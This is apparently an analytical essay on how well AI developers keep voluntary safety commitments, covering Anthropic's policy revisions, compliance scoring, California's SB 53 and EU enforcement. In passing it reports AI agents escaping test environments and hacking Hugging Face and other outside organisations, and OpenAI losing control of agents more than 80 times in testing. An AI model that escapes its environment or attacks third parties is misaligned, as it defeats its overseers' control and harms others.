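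Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the main danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from someone bypassing the safeguards than from someone stealing the weights. It also said that few employees could steal them. Critics replied that outsiders didn't know how many employees the footnote covered, and that a company shouldn't lower a requirement days before it has to meet it.

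Anthropic may be right about the risk, but its published argument doesn't depend on anything that happened that May, and the company could have made the same change in March, when it last revised the policy. The timing is reason to suspect, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic couldn't have met the old standard.

Even under the new text, it is hard to judge whether Anthropic has kept the commitment. Critics have asked whether the staff of the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models count as insiders. If so, the footnote may exclude them; otherwise, Anthropic may have to protect its weights against them. The policy doesn't settle this, and where it is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of its chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy. An outsider who also can't inspect the security has to answer "cannot be determined" under either version. The assessor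 can reach a firmer verdict, "withdrawn or rewritten", only by comparing the two versions.

### One release, four verdicts

Claude Opus 4 also raised the question of whether Anthropic had kept a promise from 2023, and the answer depends on which version of its policy is applied. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the original policy, in which the company "commit[s] to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic reached ASL-3 with Opus 4. The policy then in force described a biological weapons capability that Anthropic expected would require ASL-4, but left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 text was outdated.

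Anthropic had dropped the promise. According to the change log for March 31, 2025, the company would no longer define tests for the next level in advance, because doing so added "unnecessary complexity". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

| Text the assessor uses | What it required when Opus 4 came out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 version, if defining ASL-4 includes its safeguards | A description of the ASL-4 safeguards | Broken |
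| 2023 version, if defining ASL-4 means only naming the dangerous abilities | A description of the abilities that call for ASL-4 | Kept |
| Version 2.2, in force on the day | A fresh look at the list of thresholds | Kept, on Anthropic's account |
| All the versions in order | The 2023 promise, until March 2025 | Withdrawn or rewritten |

The first reading of the 2023 text is better than the second. When Anthropic announced the original policy, it said it had committed to writing the ASL-4 "measures" before reaching ASL-3, and a measure is something the company does about a danger.

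The last row is the fairest overall verdict. Anthropic did not break this promise, because it was no longer in force, but it would be misleading to say that the company kept its promises when it had removed this one 52 days before it would have fallen due. An assessor should judge the company's conduct by the text in force at the time, then check whether the same conduct would have broken an earlier version. If so, the verdict should be "withdrawn or rewritten", with the date of the change, the company's reasons and whether it announced the change beforehand.

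### Exceptions written in advance

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has an exception much like Anthropic's old footnote. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that its adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

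If OpenAI used this exception and met all the conditions, it would have kept its promise despite weakening its safeguards, because the framework has allowed for this from the start. If it relaxed its safeguards without an announcement, it would have broken the promise. An outsider could easily check the announcement, but would have to rely heavily on OpenAI's own judgement about the overall risk. An assessor should consider a promise with an exception like this less demanding, because a company gives up less by keeping a promise it can relax when a competitor misbehaves.

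### From verdicts to a compliance rate

Suppose a company has made 20 promises that have come due or that it withdrew early. An assessor finds that it kept eight on time and two late, broke three and rewrote two, but can't determine what happened to the other five. A scorer who counts missing evidence and rewriting as failures will report that the company kept 10 out of 20, or 50%. A scorer who counts only the promises the company clearly kept or broke will report 10 out of 13, or 77%. If the company in fact kept all five undetermined promises, the true figure is 15 out of 20, or 75%, with the rewritten promises still counted as failures.

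The same evidence could make a company look mediocre or quite reliable. Anyone who reports a single compliance rate should therefore also publish how many promises received each verdict, and separate trivial breaches from dangerous ones, as the Norwegian inspectors did.

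## What the record shows for AI developers

Public evidence from the end of 2024 suggests that the average company had kept about half of its promises to the White House. Wang and colleagues gave the sixteen signatories a mean score of 53% on 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). These scores are two years old and are best treated as a baseline.

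The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on the safety of advanced AI. Each scored at least 66%, and none of the other ten companies scored above 54%.

The Forum publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help companies keep voluntary commitments, so membership may have helped. But all six had signed in July 2023, when the White House approached the leading developers first. The July signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September signatories. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary business practices were closer to the text of the commitments. If so, these companies scored well partly because they had promised to do what they were already doing. Inflection, which signed in July but never joined the Forum, was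 an exception and scored only 37%.

Apple has a partial excuse because it signed in July 2024, five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The other companies had at least fifteen months.

### Easy points and missing ones

The companies did far better on some promises than on others:

| What the company promised | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its model can do | 16 |
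| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report what its model shouldn't be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test its model for every danger on the White House's list | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

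All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which isn't surprising because such reporting is close to advertising. They also earned the point for joining a forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium set up by the US government. But membership is weak evidence of what a company tells the other members. For the point on sharing information with the government, Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that a company had shared something non-public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified, because both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

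The companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but that is inconsistent with its scores for individual companies.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points out of three.

These zeros are hard to interpret because companies have a good reason not to disclose how they protect their weights from theft, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. Still, each of the three points went to at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping thieves.

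Companies scored an average of 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Those zeros are more damaging, because a reward programme has to be public to work.

The companies earned 256 of the 480 available points, or 53%, but their actual rate of compliance could be much higher because some evidence is missing. If the 21 points they missed on rewards were real failures, but they kept every other promise, even where there is no public evidence, they would have kept 459 out of 480, or 96%. That estimate is far too generous, because it counts reports that companies promised to publish and didn't as kept promises.

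The score could also be too high. Eight companies made no audio or image models and still received all four points for watermarking. Without those 32 points, the overall rate falls to 50%.

### How many companies published a framework

Companies' promise at Seoul to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because an outsider can look for the document. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025. Four of the twenty signatories (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai) joined only days before the summit, as MLex (2025) reported on February 7.

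The deadline seems to have had an effect. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford wrote that as the summit opened, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 released frameworks, xAI released a first version of one, and Google DeepMind updated its existing one.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count the other eight as having failed to honour their commitment. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the eight had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

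The other two are IBM and Samsung. IBM had summarised how it already governed its AI, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Earlier that year, METR (2025) had described these as similar documents published in response to the Seoul commitments. The compliance rate is 60% if these documents don't count and 70% if they do. The lower figure seems fairer, at least for IBM, which had promised a framework for managing severe risks but only summarised its existing practice.

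Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries (Cohere, G42 and Naver). None of the three Chinese signatories had. With so few companies, it is hard to say whether the difference reflects public pressure, company size or something else.

A company could also publish a framework that left out much of what it had promised at Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the companies' frameworks. In that comparison, only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contained thresholds for dangerous abilities, conditions for halting release and conditions for halting development. If compliance requires all three, the rate falls to six out of twenty, or 30%.

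That test is somewhat harsh, because a company can define a threshold by the level of risk instead of by what the model can do, and its promise at Seoul still stands even if its framework doesn't repeat it. But the gap between 30% and 70% shows how much the result depends on whether the assessor checks a document's contents or only its existence.

The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It found that Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. It didn't check the other six companies on the December list, so the number without a framework in June could have been from two to eight.

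Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a public statement in favour of banning the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. He was the only head of the nine companies in the index who had signed it. Yet his company hasn't published the much more modest document it promised at Seoul. The institute's reviewers criticised Z.ai for leaving the matter to government guidance.

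DeepSeek and Alibaba have no frameworks, but they haven't broken a promise because they never signed the Seoul commitments. The Chinese companies that did sign have no frameworks either, so signing seems to have made no difference, at least among Chinese developers.

### What a safety grade measures

The institute's index measures more than whether companies keep their word. Seven experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas against absolute standards. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The last column below shows whether each company had kept its promise to publish a framework.

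| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Framework promised at Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Published |
| OpenAI | C | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ | Published |
| Z.ai | D− | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Never promised |
| xAI | F | Published |
| DeepSeek | F | Never promised |
| Mistral | F | Not published |

xAI published its framework and got a failing grade, while Z.ai broke its promise and passed. This makes sense once one looks at what the experts graded. They considered how models performed on safety tests, whether companies worked with the military and whether they answered the institute's questionnaire. A company can do badly on all of these without breaking a promise.

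Since the previous edition, from winter 2025, grades have fallen for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek and risen for Meta. But the Future of Life Institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, so some companies may have lost marks for conduct the previous edition didn't consider.

The index is more useful for its findings on individual commitments, such as how far companies have put their frameworks into practice. In June 2026 it listed Anthropic and Meta as having implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs.

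These ratings depend heavily on what the companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), which gives the ratings from the previous November, listed xAI among the companies that had carried out most of their frameworks. In 2026 xAI didn't return the questionnaire, and its rating dropped to "in progress". xAI may have regressed, or the institute may just have lacked the information to rate it as highly. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

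Outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks are limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. The report gives three reasons: most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and there are no standard external audits.

The wording of the frameworks is another obstacle. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They graded only the documents, so a company could score well without following its framework. The scores were still low, and they concluded that vague commitments made it difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.

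*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes further and rates the accountability of these voluntary arrangements as "failing". The developers define safety, decide whether they have met their own definition, and interpret the results. That is a fair description of the problem, but it doesn't show that they are breaking their promises, because a company that judges its own compliance may still be complying.

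### Cases with a verdict

Without audits, an assessor has to rely partly on individual cases. The table below sorts the better-documented cases by verdict and includes each company's explanation where there is one.

| Verdict | Promise | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft would publish a framework for the Paris summit | They released their frameworks around the time it opened | None needed |
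| Kept | Anthropic would strengthen its safeguards if it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability | It activated them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 | It called the step precautionary |
| Kept late | Anthropic would leave no more than three months between rounds of tests | It finished one round three days late in 2024 | It said the interval had forced its teams to rush |
| Broken | Mistral and Z.ai would publish a framework for the Paris summit | Neither had done so by June 2026 | Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey; reviewers say Z.ai defers to government guidance |
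| Withdrawn or rewritten | Google wouldn't develop AI for weapons or surveillance | It dropped the promise in early 2025 | It cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape |
| Withdrawn or rewritten | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI would pause if they couldn't control severe risks | Reviewers found in 2026 that all four had weakened or voided the promise | Some cited what competitors might do |
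| Cannot be determined | Members of the Frontier Model Forum would share information about threats | The Forum says they have done so, but gives no details | The agreement covers national security risks |
| Cannot be determined | Chinese developers would assess their models for safety before release | Few have published results | They hadn't promised to publish them |

A compliance rate calculated from the rows would be misleading, because journalists and watchdogs give more attention to broken promises than to kept ones, and they write about Anthropic or Google much more than about Naver. The cases are useful because they show what companies do when a promise becomes inconvenient.

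Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 are probably the best example of a company taking a burdensome step because its own policy required it. Zhang and colleagues describe how Anthropic released the model with stronger protection for its weights and better defences against jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safeguards through deceptive prompts.

Only part of this promise is easy to check. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak the model, but outsiders can't inspect the security around the weights. Anthropic had also loosened the security requirement eight days earlier. The verdict of "kept" therefore applies only to the activation, not to the quality of the security.

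Meta's framework used to contain one of the industry's clearest promises to pause. If a model reached the critical threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the risk, it said, "we will stop development". By June 2026 Meta had replaced that framework, and a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that the company had backslid on pausing. The same reviewer thought that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and criticised OpenAI for leaving itself room to adjust its requirements if competitors behaved badly. Another reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

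These are the opinions of individual experts working for an organisation that wants companies to be more cautious. But they match the changes between the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy. The four companies also include most of the developers whose frameworks had contained all three elements promised at Seoul.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. But they would stop only if several well-funded companies, including ones in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everybody could verify. They may be right that a lone pause would accomplish little, but a joint pause would also be far easier on each company, because nobody would lose ground to a competitor. The new position is therefore much less demanding than the old promises were.

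There is no public evidence that any of the four had reached the point where its old promise required a pause, so a count of broken promises would leave out the most important change in the record.

**Google and weapons.** Google made its promise about weapons in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a military contract. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel. Wildeford sees this as a sign that Google was already moving back towards national security work, and notes that it dismissed employees who protested. Whether Nimbus broke the promise depends on how Israel used it, which would be hard for outsiders to establish. Google removed the promise in 2025, which made its record much easier to judge.

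Wildeford is generally sympathetic to voluntary commitments and allows that Google's change may have been justified, but he thinks companies tend to make bold promises when the public is worried and walk them back when their interests change. AI developers' record on military use fits that description. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic has kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

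**Testing before use.** OpenAI told the institute that some of its external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This probably didn't break the promise made at Seoul to assess a model's risks before deploying it. OpenAI may have done its own tests before staff used the model, and the companies never agreed whether giving a model to employees counts as deploying it.

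OpenAI attracted criticism because it told the institute how its external tests related to internal use, which none of the other companies did. An assessor who counts only documented problems tends to be hardest on the most open companies.

**Sharing information.** The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and worrying new abilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that they had shared such information. It didn't say which companies had shared anything, or what. Keeping this private may be sensible, because details about a security flaw could help attackers, but it means outsiders can't check the Forum's claim.

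**Chinese safety assessments.** In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to assess the safety of their models before releasing them to the public. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Zhang and colleagues go a little too far in treating this as a gap between promises and practice, because the companies had promised to do the assessments and may have done them in private. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, without publishing the results.

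Some promises can't be judged yet because they haven't come due. Meta's newer framework commits it to publishing a detailed description of how it intends its models to behave. Meta hadn't published one by June 2026, but the institute doesn't report a missed deadline.

### Which promises companies keep

Companies seem to be best at publishing documents. All sixteen White House signatories reported what their models could do, and most of the Seoul signatories published a framework. Outsiders can also check these promises most easily, which could explain part of the pattern. Even if companies protected their model weights as reliably as they published reports, they would still get low scores for security, because outsiders can't easily check it.

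The reward programmes help to separate the two explanations. Companies earned only 34% of the points for them, compared with 100% for describing what their models could do. Missing evidence can't explain much of the low score, because the programmes are nearly as visible as a published report. But they are more of a burden, because the company has to pay people to find embarrassing flaws and then act on them. This suggests that the burden of a promise affects whether companies keep it, even when outsiders can easily see the result.

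The public reports similarly suggest that a company can keep the flattering parts of a promise and neglect the rest. OpenAI, the highest scorer, did not earn the points for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. Wang and colleagues may have set a demanding standard, but secrecy doesn't excuse the missed points, because the companies had promised to publish this information.

Some evidence favors the developers. Despite its criticism, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* acknowledges that several developers have delayed or restricted releases because of their own tests. In 2026 Anthropic built a model called Mythos that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and web browser. The institute includes it among the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Holding back such a product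 presumably costs a company a lot of money.

A restricted release doesn't necessarily mean that the company kept a promise. It may have been worried about lawsuits, or about the government, which ordered Anthropic to suspend a safer successor to Mythos within days of its release. To count the restriction as compliance, an assessor would have to find the sentence in the company's policy that required it and show that the company would have preferred an unrestricted release.

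Every other costly promise would need the same two steps, and for most of them the evidence is inside the company. Outsiders know that twelve companies have published a framework, but not how often a safety team's test results have delayed a release, how often managers have overruled the team, or how many of the companies that scored zero on security had in fact secured their model weights. Compliance with costly promises may be high, but nobody has confirmed it, and that would require giving someone independent access to the evidence.

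## How much checking and punishment AI developers face

Very few outsiders can make an AI company hand over its internal records. Until recently, a company that broke a safety promise risked bad publicity and, at worst, a lawsuit for misleading people. In 2026 it became illegal in California for a large developer to break its own safety framework, and the European Union began enforcing its AI Act against the developers of the most powerful models.

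The second premise of the Harrington paradox is that firms face little checking and punishment. Testing it requires estimating both how likely punishment is and how large it would be. Much of the evidence on whether developers keep their promises is from 2024 and 2025, so penalties that didn't exist then can't explain the behavior it records.

### Who can check

Watchdogs work mainly from what companies publish. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, can compare a company's framework with its latest system card to look for gaps. It doesn't need permission to do this, but it won't find a breach that left no public trace. Journalists sometimes learn of such breaches because employees talk to them.

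| Who checks | What they can see | Must the company consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdogs and journalists | Published documents, released models, leaks | No |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to show them | Yes |
| US government testers | Unreleased models, under agreements with the company | Yes |
| Employees | Their own work and what colleagues tell them | No |
| California's attorney general | Documents he demands by subpoena | No |
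| The EU's AI Office | Answers to formal requests for information | No |

The people with the best technical access mostly depend on the developer's consent. Evaluators who test an unreleased model can learn things that no watchdog could, but the developer chooses them and can decline to invite any. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so, unless its own safety framework promised outside evaluation.

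An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by independent assessors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but the governor vetoed it. Even with such a law, qualified auditors might have been hard to find. The Institute for Security and Technology objected to a policy blueprint from OpenAI on the grounds that third-party audits would rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet.

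Regulators can demand documents, but a company can still be slow or selective in answering. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

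That is one side's account in a lawsuit. But according to the same complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody could have worked out that number from a system card, so a subpoena can reveal a lot even when a company answers it grudgingly.

SB 53 also forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the attorney general that the company has broken the law, or to use contracts to stop them from doing so. Since breaking a framework is now illegal, an employee who reveals that the company skipped a promised test may have legal protection that didn't exist in 2025.

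The chance of punishment is the chance that somebody notices a breach multiplied by the chance that an official then acts. If officials act on 5% of the breaches that come to light, a company that leaves a promised section out of a system card has about a 5% chance of punishment, because the omission is almost sure to be noticed. A company that skips an internal test, with a 20% chance of discovery, has a 1% chance of punishment. These percentages are illustrative, because SB 53 is too new for anyone to have measured the real ones.

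### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model, or begun to train one, with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out what these large developers must do:

1. The company writes a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights.
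2. It publishes the framework on its website and complies with it.
3. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a report that summarises the risk assessments it did under the framework and their results. A system card can serve as this report.
4. It reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

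The California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2025) sets a penalty for a company that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a forbidden false statement or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes, so a watchdog that finds a clear breach can only complain.

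The law thus requires developers to set danger thresholds and keep to them, but doesn't specify where the thresholds should be. One developer could promise to hold back any model that gives modest help to a would-be bomb-maker, while another could promise to hold back only a model that could build the bomb itself. Both would comply if they did what they had written, but the first would have far more opportunities to break the law.

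*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a sensible reason for this design. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, and AI changes too fast for lawmakers to set good rules in advance. The law leaves companies to design their own precautions and lets governments verify what the companies say. Verification is the weaker part, because a company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, and the state keeps confidential the summaries it receives about the risks of internal use.

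Read literally, the rule about changes would also let a company rewrite its framework, release a model under the new text the next day and publish the change almost a month later. A court might reject this reading, since the company must also publish the framework it follows. But the law clearly allows a company to weaken a promise, publish its reasons and then do what the old promise forbade.

A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk or whether it is following its framework. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. This clause could matter because companies also make promises outside the framework that SB 53 requires, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework. Breaking such a promise might not violate the duty to follow the legal framework, but lying about having kept it could still be illegal.

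### The missing risk tiers

The most direct test of SB 53 so far concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on the company's legal obligations published in May 2026. The framework set out risk tiers in four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI said it would assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three in each category. Each tier had its own safeguards.

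In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards gave a tier for any of the four categories or had a section corresponding to any of them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

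OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said it invested heavily in evaluating new risks and shared its findings in system cards and frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks, and said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit specific regulations. OpenAI had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks.

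This answer is fairly good for cyberattacks, since readers of the Astra system card learned roughly what a tier would have conveyed, but poor for loss of control. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, and SB 53 explicitly counts a model that evades its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk. Either OpenAI assigned a tier privately and had to summarise the result when it released the model, or it never assigned one and didn't follow its framework.

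Harmful manipulation is a harder case because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it. The definition covers weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, and loss of control. OpenAI could therefore argue that its promise about manipulation can't be enforced under the law.

On the public evidence, OpenAI seems to have broken its promise on the loss-of-control tier, though a court might disagree. This is odd, because writing down four numbers takes almost no effort if the company has already done the tests, so even a small expected penalty should have been enough to make it comply. Perhaps OpenAI hadn't done the tests, or didn't want to trigger the safeguards attached to a high tier. It may also have treated the framework as a description of what it was already doing. Complying would have been a substantial burden only under the first two explanations.

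In February, before it published the new framework, OpenAI disputed an accusation by the Midas Project, a watchdog, that it had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the text but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. According to OpenAI, a model with high cyber risk needed the extra safeguards only if it could also operate independently for long periods, which this one couldn't. OpenAI had tried to clarify this in the safety report it released with the model.

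OpenAI may well have meant that all along. But it is hard to punish a company that breaks its own rule on one reading and then publishes the other reading, especially when the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Vague wording therefore lowers the chance of a penalty even when the company's conduct is public.

### What California has done since

California doesn't seem to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 for the missing tiers or anything else. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has pursued OpenAI mainly over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that he opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September.

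Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair competition law also covers business practices that other statutes forbid, so the case could still involve SB 53. But the introduction is about hacking and poor monitoring, not missing tiers. The state had earlier said that the July incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

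The attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it said it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, because the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Deception law can therefore apply to a voluntary commitment, even though no law required it, if the company misled people by making it.

The remedies could also be much more expensive than an SB 53 penalty. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. It said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

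Two months after a watchdog alleged a breach of the new law, the state brought its major case. The alleged breach harmed nobody directly, whereas the state's case concerned an attack on another company and apparently relied mainly on older laws. A single case can't establish a pattern, but this one suggests that the state is much more likely to punish a developer when a broken promise leads to visible harm. If a company skips a test and no harm follows, the state may never act.

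Fining paper mills improved compliance at neighbouring mills, but California hasn't yet won a similar penalty against an AI developer under SB 53. Even one modest penalty might lead every developer to raise its estimate of the risk of being penalised.

### Other ways to punish a developer

**Other states.** Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, partly under a law against deceptive trade practices. PPC Land (2026) reported that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 100,000 misled customers were a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. At least eight states have sued over what ChatGPT allegedly does to its users. Those suits are about the safety of a consumer product, and probably only some of the statements at issue are safety commitments of the kind made at the White House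 or in Seoul.

*Trust but Verify* reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A company that breaks its own safety framework may therefore eventually face penalties in more than one state. This would raise the maximum fine. It would also make punishment more likely, because one attorney general might pursue a breach that another ignored.

California also has leverage over OpenAI from the company's 2025 restructuring. The state negotiated concessions, including an assurance that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). An assurance that general would be hard to enforce by itself, but other developers have given California nothing comparable in return for permission to restructure.

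**Investors** who buy a company's shares can sue if it misled them about something important and they lost money when the truth came out. The damages depend on their losses, so for a very valuable company they could be far larger than a $1 million penalty. But a plaintiff usually has to show that the company made a false statement, and "we aim to develop AI responsibly" is too vague to be false. It is also hard to call a policy change deceptive if the company announced it openly. Investor suits mainly threaten a company that says it is keeping a specific promise when it knows it isn't.

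**The European Union.** The European Commission can investigate suspected violations of the AI Act and fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. That autumn, it sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

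On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose agents had hacked outside organisations. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. As of December 6, neither company faced a formal investigation or a fine.

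The Commission may also lack legal authority over the two incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such a failure.

The EU is enforcing the AI Act, not the companies' promises. The two overlap when a company has promised something that the Act also requires, such as assessing and reducing severe risks. A developer that broke a promise to pause might face no EU penalty if its remaining precautions satisfied the Act.

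US federal officials can stop a release, as they did with Anthropic's successor to Mythos. Losing a new product would hurt a developer more than almost any fine. But the decision to block a release need not depend on whether the developer has kept its promises, so federal pressure gives developers a strong reason to avoid alarming officials and only a weak one to follow their own frameworks.

### What a week's delay is worth

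Suppose a developer has promised to finish a set of safety tests before each major release. The tests are running late, and it must either delay the release by a week or break the promise. The smallest company with SB 53's full duties has yearly revenue of just over $500 million, which makes a convenient starting point:

| | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in an average week | $500 million ÷ 52 | $9.6 million |
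| Cost of the delay | 10% of a week's revenue | $960,000 |
| Largest possible penalty | One violation of SB 53 | $1 million |
| Expected penalty | 10% chance of the full penalty | $100,000 |

Under Becker's rule, the company breaks its promise because doing so saves $860,000 on average. Keeping the promise would become cheaper only if the chance of a full penalty reached 96%.

Both 10% figures are guesses. The delay might cost much less if customers waited a week for the new model, because the company would still receive most of the money later. If it lost only 1% of a week's revenue, the delay would cost $96,000 and the company would narrowly prefer to keep its promise. The delay might cost more if a competitor released a better model that week and took customers permanently.

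The leading developers are probably in a different position from this small one. Under the same assumptions, a delay would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue $19 million, so it would break the promise even if it were certain to pay the $1 million penalty. The cost of a delay grows with the business, but the legal cap on the penalty is the same for both companies.

The penalty also depends on the number of violations. OpenAI allegedly omitted four tiers from each of three system cards. If a court treated each missing tier as a separate violation, the maximum would be $12 million, and a 10% chance of paying it would make the expected penalty $1.2 million. That would be enough to deter the smaller company, but not the larger one, from a one-week shortcut.

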